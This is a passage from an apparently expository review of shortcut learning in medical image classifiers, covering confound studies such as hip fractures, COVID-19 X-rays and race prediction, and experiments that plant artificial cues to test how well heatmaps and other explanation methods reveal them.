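Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested for this without a second hospital. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of them from patients with a fracture. Each X-ray came with 5 facts about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order.

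Their models could predict all 19 of these from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.98 for its manufacturer, compared with 0.78 for the fracture. A model that saw no image and used only the facts about how the hospital handled the case predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. An image model could therefore easily predict fractures indirectly, by inferring those facts from the image.

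To find out whether it took that route, they built test sets by *matching*. For each X-ray with a fracture, they chose one without a fracture whose recorded facts were as similar as possible. In such a test set, the matched facts carry little or no information about fracture, so a model that depends on them loses its advantage:

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
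| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all facts about the patient | 0.67 |
| Matched on facts about the patient and the hospital's handling | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. Many careful developers would match only on age and sex, which would not have revealed the problem.

The network's design probably made it especially prone to relying on unintended cues. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels, and kept only the ten directions in which the network's features varied most. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin crack in a bone would barely affect them. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a similar situation, in which a model relies more on a cue that varies in a few dominant directions.

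Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on another team's hip fracture model, from Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model located the hip joint, cropped the image around it, and kept a resolution of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Its training set was about twice as large and had a higher rate of fractures. The test found no sign of a shortcut, but it was less strict because the Adelaide data had fewer recorded variables to match on.

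A hospital might accept a fully automatic system that used information about the scanner and the patient's history, as long as it stayed accurate. The problem is greater when a doctor combines the model's score with other information. If the score already reflects a patient's fall, a doctor who also considers the fall counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and patient information as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, while a model trained on both together reached 0.86.

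### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

In the pneumonia data, some NIH patients had pneumonia and many Mount Sinai patients did not. But early datasets for detecting COVID-19 often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with 408 positive ones from a GitHub collection, much of it taken from figures in scientific papers. (Kauffmann and colleagues later used the same two sources in their study of PubMedCLIP.) The second dataset came from Spain, with negative X-rays from one hospital in Valencia and positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. Networks trained on the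 first dataset did very well on held-out X-rays from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones.

Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out X-rays from the same source and poorly on the other dataset. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer because a single team had published both parts.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop in performance. One was that large networks might be especially prone to learning such cues, but two simpler models generalised no better. Another was that the two datasets might define the disease differently. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. When they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19,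 the drop remained.

DeGrave and colleagues next computed heatmaps with *expected gradients*, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here the negative training X-rays. Some heatmaps were bright over the lungs, but many were also bright over the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, over arrows and other annotations, and along the edges of the image, where the position of the patient's shoulders differed between the sources. They chose this method partly for its theoretical guarantees, but the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods of this kind, so the heatmaps are better treated as suggestions of what to test.

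A second method generated altered X-rays. The researchers trained one network to turn negative X-rays into images that another network could not distinguish from positive ones, and a third network to do the reverse. Training penalized the two converting networks if an image converted one way and then back differed from the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as expected from the disease, but their side markers and the brightness along their borders also changed.

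The networks that altered the images learned from the X-rays alone, so their changes show how the sources differed, whether or not the COVID-19 classifiers used those differences. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions on the altered images, but each image contained several changes at once, so this did not show which ones affected the predictions.

Finally, DeGrave and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 on the negative one by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log odds) and lowered them on the positive one by a factor of about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds on the positive X-ray as much as the markers did, and only four raised them more on the negative one. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray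 to the top corners of the image also raised the odds, by a factor of about 700.

Those factors show that the networks relied on markers, but they come from individual images, so they can't be used to measure how much of the networks' overall accuracy depended on markers. Editing X-rays by hand is slow, and *RoentMod* (2026) uses a generative model to make such edits.

### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital

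DeGrave and colleagues warn against assuming that the half of the performance that survived on outside data came from real signs of disease. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as reliably in new hospitals as in the original ones. If men test positive more often in both places, a model can use sex as a shortcut in both. The difference in patient positioning was also present in both datasets, so it could serve as a shortcut too.

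They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much each of these cues contributed to the half of the performance that remained.

Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 80% of sick patients are too weak to stand and have a portable X-ray, while 80% of healthy patients use the fixed machine. A model that classifies patients as sick whenever their X-ray is portable, and as healthy otherwise, will be 80% accurate at both hospitals. On a ward where every patient has a portable X-ray, it would classify everyone as sick, and if half of them are healthy, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

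Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A model that detects tubes may do well at any hospital, because doctors everywhere use the same treatment, but in an emergency department it would miss patients who have not yet been treated.

The choice of outside hospital for testing also matters. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 British hospital centres. The models did about as well as radiologists on British patients, including those from a separate hospital trust in Leeds, but generalised poorly to patients abroad. A developer who tested only in Leeds would have met the usual standard for external testing but overestimated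 how well the models generalise.

A drop in performance on outside data does not prove that a model used a shortcut. The outside test set came from a hospital in Granada, and 176 of its 426 positive X-rays showed mild signs of COVID-19 or none. Harkness and colleagues found that the models routinely failed on mild cases, so a model that relied only on the lungs might also have done worse there.

An external test can detect a model's reliance on a cue only if the test breaks the link between the cue and the label. Badgeley and colleagues broke many such links at once with patients from a single hospital, because they had recorded the scanner, the department and other possible cues. An external test is more useful for cues that nobody has recorded, but only if those cues happen to differ at the new hospital.

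### Refried beans and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained standard image networks to identify, from knee X-rays, patients who avoided refried beans and patients who avoided beer. A knee X-ray should not reveal either habit, but the networks achieved an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

There is no medical reason for a knee to show either habit, so this success had to come from other properties of the image that were associated with the answers. Hill and colleagues linked it to several confounders, including differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. A network could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. Demographics may have contributed too, since drinking habits vary with age and sex, and a knee X-ray may contain hints of both. Hill says the problem goes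 beyond clues to race or gender.

The researchers also tried to remove the cues by processing the images, with little success. When they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before. A network may therefore have relied on a cue even if blocking that cue does not reduce its accuracy.

The result gives other researchers a useful standard of comparison. They might report that X-rays reveal some previously unknown trait with an AUC of 0.7. A network can predict beer consumption about as well, so they would need to rule out equipment, site and similar explanations before making a medical claim.

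### The outline of the brain

Sometimes image processing creates the suspected cue. Before training a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, researchers often use software to remove the skull and everything else outside the brain. This step, called *skull-stripping*, leaves a sharp artificial edge around the brain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that networks were using this edge instead of subtler changes in the brain tissue.

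Researchers took 990 scans from patients with Alzheimer's and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the data: greyscale scans and black-and-white scans made at three brightness thresholds, each with and without skull-stripping. Converting a scan to black and white removes the fine differences between grey and white matter but keeps much of the brain's shape.

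Average accuracy was 71.1% on the full greyscale scans and 81.6% on the skull-stripped ones. On skull-stripped scans reduced to black and white, it was still between 78.1% and 81.6%. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation were brightest along the boundary of the brain, and those for the skull-stripped scans were fairly similar with and without the grey shades.

The accuracy figures show that shape alone is enough for about the same performance, but not that the greyscale network ignored the tissue. The evidence that it relied on the outline therefore comes mostly from the heatmaps. Tinauer and colleagues did not, for instance, give one patient's scan the outline of another's and check whether the prediction changed.

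Whether this is a shortcut is also debatable. Alzheimer's makes the brain shrink, so the brain's outline can be real evidence of the disease, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis. A black-and-white version with the skull still present reached 78.0%, which suggests that much of the useful information about shape doesn't depend on skull-stripping. Tinauer and colleagues call the outline an unintended cue because they wanted the network to find changes in the tissue. A clinic that only wanted to measure shrinkage accurately might accept this cue, as long as the software drew the outline equally well for every patient and scanner.

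*Mask of Truth* (2025) covered different parts of medical images to test whether networks could still make a diagnosis without the relevant region. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray diagnosis. The accuracy figures gave no sign of a shortcut in detecting glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. The paper also warns that a heatmap can highlight the correct region when the network is using the wrong feature within it.

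### A signal that nobody could locate

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White, which radiologists generally cannot tell from a scan. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out data and 0.96 to 0.98 on data from other sources. Unlike the researchers who investigated markers, scanners and hospitals, Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue their networks used. They define race as a social, political and legal category, and their result does not imply that it is a biological one.

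They tried one explanation after another:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses on record with an AUC of at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body type together reached 0.65.
- Removing the brightest parts of the image, mainly bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.
- Filtering out the coarse structure left images that the radiologists on the team could not even recognise as X-rays, yet the networks still did well. Filtering out the fine detail reduced performance substantially only when the images were badly degraded.
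- Shrinking the images to 4 × 4 pixels reduced performance but left it above chance.
- In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for nearly the same performance as the whole.

Heatmaps did little to show which cues the models used to predict a patient's race. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that the heatmaps highlighted, performance fell, but the AUC was still at least 0.67. Nearly every part of the image seems to carry some information about race.

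Later studies partly explain how models predict race from medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews work showing that the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam contributes a lot, and that a model can predict race just from how many pixels have each shade of grey. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on known confounders. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders.

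Differences between machines or sites can't fully explain these results. Gichoya and colleagues had earlier found that the networks still predicted race well when all the training images came from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. However, staff may position patients differently even in the same room.

A network's ability to recognise race also does not show that a diagnostic model uses it. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models do, because earlier work had found that they missed disease more often in Black patients, but they did not test this link. Sutariya and Petersen cite later work by Glocker and colleagues, in which such gaps tended to disappear after correction for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Glocker and colleagues also found about as much information about race in the features of single-disease models as in those of a network trained on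 everyday photographs, whereas one would expect more in the disease models if they had learned race as a shortcut.

Sutariya and Petersen's own results are consistent with this. They trained a network to diagnose chest diseases, froze its features, and trained a classifier to predict race from them. The classifier's AUC was 0.639 on data from the same source and 0.623 on outside data. Gichoya and colleagues obtained far higher AUCs by training networks specifically to recognise race, though the two studies used different patients and racial categories.

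Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the race-prediction score on outside data to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis (an AUC of 0.738 instead of 0.742). On data from the original source, cropping made no real difference to race prediction. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 on the outside data but grew slightly on the original data, so the evidence that cropping makes diagnosis fairer is weak.

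Even if a frozen feature predicts race, it may not affect the diagnosis. An image edit like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap would show whether it does, but the race signal is spread over the whole image, so nobody knows exactly what to change.

### How common is the problem?

A single well-confirmed case proves that a shortcut can arise under ordinary research practice. It can also show that a common safeguard is inadequate, as when the matched test showed that balancing age and sex was not enough. But these cases can't be used to estimate what share of medical models rely on shortcuts, because the researchers did not choose them at random. DeGrave and colleagues studied COVID-19 models because the data looked almost ideal for producing shortcuts, and Hill and colleagues chose traits that a model could plausibly predict only by using shortcuts.

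The published record could overstate or understate how common shortcuts are. Teams that look for a shortcut and find none have less to publish, but many developers never look, and the cues that are hardest to notice will be missing from the literature. The Adelaide model is valuable partly because it gave a negative result on the same test that exposed a failure elsewhere.

Products in clinical use may differ from the research models in these studies. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. Their developers may have used larger and more varied datasets, or pooled data from different hospitals as Zech and colleagues did.

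To estimate how many AI imaging devices rely on shortcuts, researchers would have to run the same tests on a sample of them. Tests that match patients by scanner, department and symptoms would need scans with records of all three. When Badgeley and colleagues published their study, the largest public radiology datasets lacked details of how hospitals had acquired and handled the images.

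## Experiments with planted cues: which explanations find them

When nobody has recorded the scanner or the department, researchers can't be sure which cues a medical model uses, so they can't be sure whether an explanation of it is right. They can get around this by planting a cue themselves. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Add an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, and train a model on them.
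2. Train a comparison model that has no reason to use the cue.
3. Add the cue to new images, and confirm that it changes the predictions of the model trained with the cue but not those of the comparison model.
4. Explain both models' predictions, and see whether the explanations reveal which model relies on the cue.

The third step matters because models sometimes ignore a cue that predicts the label, as BERT and RoBERTa did with one of Ravuru and Srivastava's ten cues. The comparison model helps catch false alarms, since a heatmap that highlights the tag in both models is not evidence of reliance on it.

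### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used this design to evaluate heatmaps, a concept test and a ranking of training examples (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). Their networks estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognised ten breeds of dog. The planted cues were a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class, usually "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays.

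To verify reliance, Adebayo and colleagues defined a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, then added the cue to each. The score is the fraction that the model then assigned to that class. If 90 of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when a tag is added, the score is 0.9. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Their results therefore describe models that rely on a cue very strongly or hardly at all.

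They then compared pairs of explanations:

- The *known-cue measure* takes an image with the cue and compares the spurious model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The *unknown-cue measure* (which they call "cause for concern") takes an image without the cue and compares the two models' explanations. A high value means that nothing in the explanation would warn a user who has only ordinary images.
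- The *false-alarm measure* takes an image with the cue and compares the two models' explanations. A high value means that the normal model also appears to rely on the cue. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one.

For heatmaps, they measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for two random images. They count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. Besides input gradients and integrated gradients, they tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network. These are the results for hand X-rays:

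| Cue and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal model against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
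| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps showed it for models that used it and, only a little less clearly, for models that did not. On the dog pictures, the normal model's input gradients matched the ideal explanation slightly better than the spurious model's (0.76 against 0.71). A developer who saw a bright tag on such a heatmap would learn almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

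The heatmaps failed with the blur even though the testers knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues note that Yilun Zhou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. Zhou and colleagues controlled how far models depended on chosen features and found that the several attribution methods they tested were also ineffective for cues that are hard to see.

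The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no useful warning when the user doesn't know the cue. Yet most of their values for the tag are below 0.4, which on their scale means that the two models' heatmaps looked quite different. Two normal models trained from different starting points might differ as much, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the cue. A developer would also have only one model, with nothing to compare it to. The practical argument for their conclusion is stronger, because a heatmap of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag. They also tested the conclusion on people in a separate study.

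The concept test was TCAV. A radiologist marked six regions of the hand that specialists inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and Adebayo and colleagues tested these regions along with the planted cues. The scores of the spurious and normal models differed significantly when they tested for the tag or the stripes, but not when they tested for blur. With only the six anatomical concepts, they could not distinguish the models for any of the cues. A tester who never thought of hospital tags would therefore have seen normal scores from a model that depended on one. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

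A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts, to avoid having to guess which concepts to test. In one trial, it isolated the tag in its own segment in only 25% of examples, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The researchers ranked training examples using influence functions. These can be inaccurate for deep networks, so they calculated them for a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for a spurious model than for a normal one. This method worked for all three cues, including the blur that heatmaps missed, but the tester has to choose a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

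One common way to check a ranking of training images is to count how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a good model finds members of a class similar. Misleadingly, the models trained with the planted cue did better on this check than the normal ones, presumably because the cue made the images of one class more alike.

### Information that people cannot see

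Two explanations can look alike to a person and still differ in ways a program could detect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) measures this by training a classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a cue-reliant model or a clean one. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of models that were not used to train it, so 50% means it did no better than chance.

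The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is good enough, its average error ℓ satisfies

ℓ ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, between the explanations of reliant models and those of clean ones. D is 1 if the two sets never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for this approximation, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

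They used two collections of computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models. The classifier learned from 70 of each and faced the other 30 in the test. Its accuracy was:

| Shapes and cue | Integrated gradients | Training-example ranking | Concept extraction |
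|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Three-dimensional, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Three-dimensional, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Three-dimensional, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Most surprisingly, for the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right about at least 98% of the images that had no cue and came from classes unrelated to the cue. A person would see nothing suspicious in heatmaps of these images.

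So the explanations contained a lot of information about reliance, but a developer could not easily use it. The classifier had learned from 140 models that the researchers already knew to be reliant or not, and all the reliant ones used the same cue as the models in the test. Anyone who could assemble such a training set would already know the cue. Training on altered images may also change a network in ways unrelated to how it uses the cue, and the classifier may have detected those changes. A more realistic test would train the classifier on tags and stripes and then test it on a cue it had not seen.

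Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They compared an ideal heatmap, which pointed to the planted stripe whenever appropriate, with one made of random noise. On the known-cue measure, the ideal heatmap scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, while their own classifier reached 82.3% with the ideal heatmap and 51.2% with the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images, so the high score for noise probably depends on how researchers construct and scale the heatmaps. Even so, this result is a good reason to report the score of a random explanation.

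### Artefacts in chest X-rays

All four heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested use gradients. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared a wider range of methods on models that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They modelled their cues on real artefacts: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, and a slanted area that hid part of the lower edge. They added each cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. The test X-rays had the cue in the same proportion, so as the cue became more common, the models' AUC rose to almost 1.

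Sun and colleagues graded the explanations only on X-rays where adding the cue reversed the prediction. They calculated what share of the cue's pixels were among the 10% of pixels in the image with the highest scores. They also measured how much the explanation changed when they added the cue, since an explanation that stays the same while the prediction reverses can't show the reason for the prediction.

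The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave the cue about the same importance whether or not the training data had contained it. This fits the hand X-ray results. There, guided backpropagation had the best known-cue score for the tag, so an experiment without a comparison model would have ranked it first, but it also had the highest false-alarm score.

The best method for an ordinary network was a version of SHAP, software that approximates Shapley values. This version hides whole regions of the image and records how the output changes. It was extremely good at finding the tag, which is small enough to fit inside one region, but had trouble with the long, thin lines. An auditor could presumably try regions of several shapes, but would again have to guess something about the cue.

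Attri-Net gave the best balance across the three cues, and it was the only method that showed the bright lines in a form people could interpret. It is a classifier that first produces a map of the evidence for each disease and then makes its prediction from that map with a simple formula, so the map is part of the decision. Because Attri-Net is itself a classifier, a hospital can't use it to explain another network that is already installed.

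Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking a trained network, which seems reasonable when the cue is a small, visible object like a tag. But both of their measures required knowing where the cue was, and the study did not test whether people would notice it.

### A watermark that carries no information

A tag on an X-ray is usually bright and has sharp edges. A heatmap might highlight it because the model uses it, or just because it stands out. *Feature salience* describes an experiment designed to tell these two reasons apart.

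The researchers took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In one, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information. The last had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 networks, from five random splits of the data and five starting points. The networks' average AUC shows what they had learned:

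| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with half of each | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs relied on it, since their AUC fell by 0.133 when it stopped predicting the label. The networks trained with it equally often on both animals performed about equally well in every test.

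Next, the researchers computed heatmaps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels were twice as important as a typical pixel. For cat pictures with a watermark, the averages were:

| Heatmap method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
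|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

A simple edge detector, which uses no information about any network, gave 1.79. The watermark's scores were highest for networks trained without it.

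Across all the pictures, whether the watermark was present explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its score, depending on the method. Whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%. This slightly understates the difference between the networks, because it includes pictures without the watermark, on which they could hardly differ. A more direct comparison uses the same cat pictures before and after the researchers added the watermark. With integrated gradients, adding it raised the score by 0.78 in the networks that relied on it and by 0.69 in those for which it had been uninformative, so nearly nine tenths of the first increase had nothing to do with the shortcut.

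The difference was consistently in the right direction and highly statistically significant. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier may have exploited this kind of information, with the advantage that it could use the whole heatmap instead of one average. But a developer with a single network has nothing to compare it with, and a score of 1.89 would look much the same as 1.72.

### Why the brightness of a pixel matters

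The researchers then reversed how the computer stores colours, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant brightest. The pictures looked the same to a person, and new networks trained on them performed about as well. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε version of layer-wise relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the score of its pixels. Integrated gradients did the same, except in the networks trained without watermarks. With deconvolution and the αβ version of layer-wise relevance propagation, adding the watermark still raised the score.

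The formula for integrated gradients may explain this. It multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which was zero here. A bright watermark pixel might have the value 0.9 under normal encoding and 0.1 under the reversed one. If the gradient is equally strong in both cases, the score falls to a ninth. The pixel's score therefore depends partly on the arbitrary choice of which colour counts as zero.

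This could also help explain the results on hand X-rays. A method that favours bright areas and sharp edges will tend to highlight tags and stripes whether or not the model uses them, which produces false alarms. It will also tend to miss a blurred background, because blurring removes edges.

### How far the watermark result reaches

One reason for caution about the experiment is that the researchers took the absolute value of each pixel's score before averaging, which discards the distinction between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat". Suppose a watermark has four pixels, with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 in network A and 3, 3, −3 and −3 in network B. The average absolute score is 3 in both networks, but the total contribution is 12 in A and 0 in B. A network that uses some parts of the watermark as suppressors, to cancel other parts, might look like network B. Adding up the signed scores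 could distinguish the networks better than the published analysis did.

The high scores from networks that had never seen a watermark are also partly justified, because watermarks affected those networks' predictions. In the AUC table, their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the images of each animal had a watermark, and to 0.847 when most of the dog images and few of the cat images did. The further drop suggests that the watermark pushed predictions towards "cat", so these networks seem to have relied on it to some extent. The heatmap could not show whether a network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or was merely disturbed by something new.

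The networks trained on informative watermarks also relied on them only partly. The watermark matched the label in 80% of their training pictures, and the networks could still tell cats from dogs fairly well without it. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious only if the cue reversed at least 85% of its predictions. With reliance that strong, the heatmaps would probably differ more clearly.

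A second experiment in *Feature salience* partly answers this objection. The researchers used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.968, which fell to 0.643 on pictures where lightness did not predict the label. Although these networks relied much more heavily on lightness, the importance that every method except deconvolution gave it still depended mostly on how light the test picture was. Training had some effect on these methods, most noticeably on the αβ version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance only in the networks that had learned to use it.

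Both experiments used small networks of one general design and the default settings of each heatmap method, so other combinations may do better.

### The horse tag reconsidered

*Feature salience* uses these results to question the best-known success of heatmaps, the discovery that a Fisher vector classifier recognised horses by a source tag. The tag was conspicuous text, so the heatmap might have highlighted it even if the classifier had ignored it.

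But Lapuschkin and colleagues backed up the heatmap by cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a picture of a car, which confirmed the discovery.

They also compared the model with a deep network, whose heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider. This suggests that the heatmaps did not only reflect what stands out in a picture. If they had, the two models' heatmaps should have been more alike. The evidence is not decisive, because the models have very different designs and the heatmap method works through each differently.

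Heatmaps can therefore still help researchers choose which edits to try, though some effort will be wasted on false leads. Their more serious weakness is that they may never reveal inconspicuous cues.

### Tracing a prediction to part of a training image

When the cue is missing from the test image, no heatmap of that image can show it. A ranking of training examples can find training images that contain the cue, but it doesn't show which part of those images mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines the two approaches by drawing the heatmap on the training image.

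They start with the direction in which a small training step on each image would move the network's weights. The influence of a training image on a test image is the cosine of the angle between their two directions:

S = cos(∇L(train), ∇L(test))

If S is close to 1, learning from the training image also reduces the error on the test image. If S is negative, it increases the error. They then calculate how S would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly:

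score of training pixel i = ∂S/∂xi

In one demonstration, the training pictures of sheep had a red square added in the corner, but those of cows did not. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one of these mistakes, a standard heatmap method called Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the problem. The most influential training pictures were of sheep with the red square, and the new method highlighted the square.

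They also checked that the highlighted pixels mattered for training. In one version of the test, they kept the top 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. This reduced the error on the corresponding test image by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels increased it by 0.083.

Another experiment varied how many training pictures of dogs had a coloured square. As the proportion rose, networks increasingly mistook ships with the square for dogs, and more of the highest-scoring training pixels fell inside the square. This is encouraging, but a gradient-based method might highlight a bright square even if the network didn't rely on it, and when more dogs have squares, there are more squares to highlight. Repeating the analysis with squares spread equally over dogs, ships and cars,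 as in the watermark experiment, would be useful.

Bacha and George found that influence functions were worse than cosine similarity at choosing training images, because they often returned odd or mislabelled ones.

### Recurring sounds

A model's output is in some ways easier to explain for recordings than for images, because researchers can silence part of a recording and run the model again. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) cut each recording into segments of a tenth of a second. They ran the model on 3,000 copies with different stretches silenced or replaced by noise. They then trained a second, simpler model to predict the first model's output from which segments were masked, and this showed how much each segment mattered.

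To test this on a shortcut, they added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a segment with a cough ranked above one without it 92% of the time. In their example, the explanation for a model trained without added coughs assigned most importance to the word "great" and some to the cough. As with the watermark, this could correctly indicate that an unfamiliar sound affected the output.

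When researchers don't know the right explanation, they often test a method by removing the parts of the input it scores highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. The study also gives a reason to prefer planted cues to this test. On recordings of drum hits, where the model had to count the kick drums, the test ranked SHAP as the best method, even though SHAP was the worst at locating the actual kicks.

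Given a list of important moments, someone still has to listen to each recording and notice what the recordings have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated much of this work. They kept the most important tenth of each recording and silenced the rest. Six AI models that can process sound described what remained, and a language model condensed the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into a short list of recurring sounds. A sound stayed on the list if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

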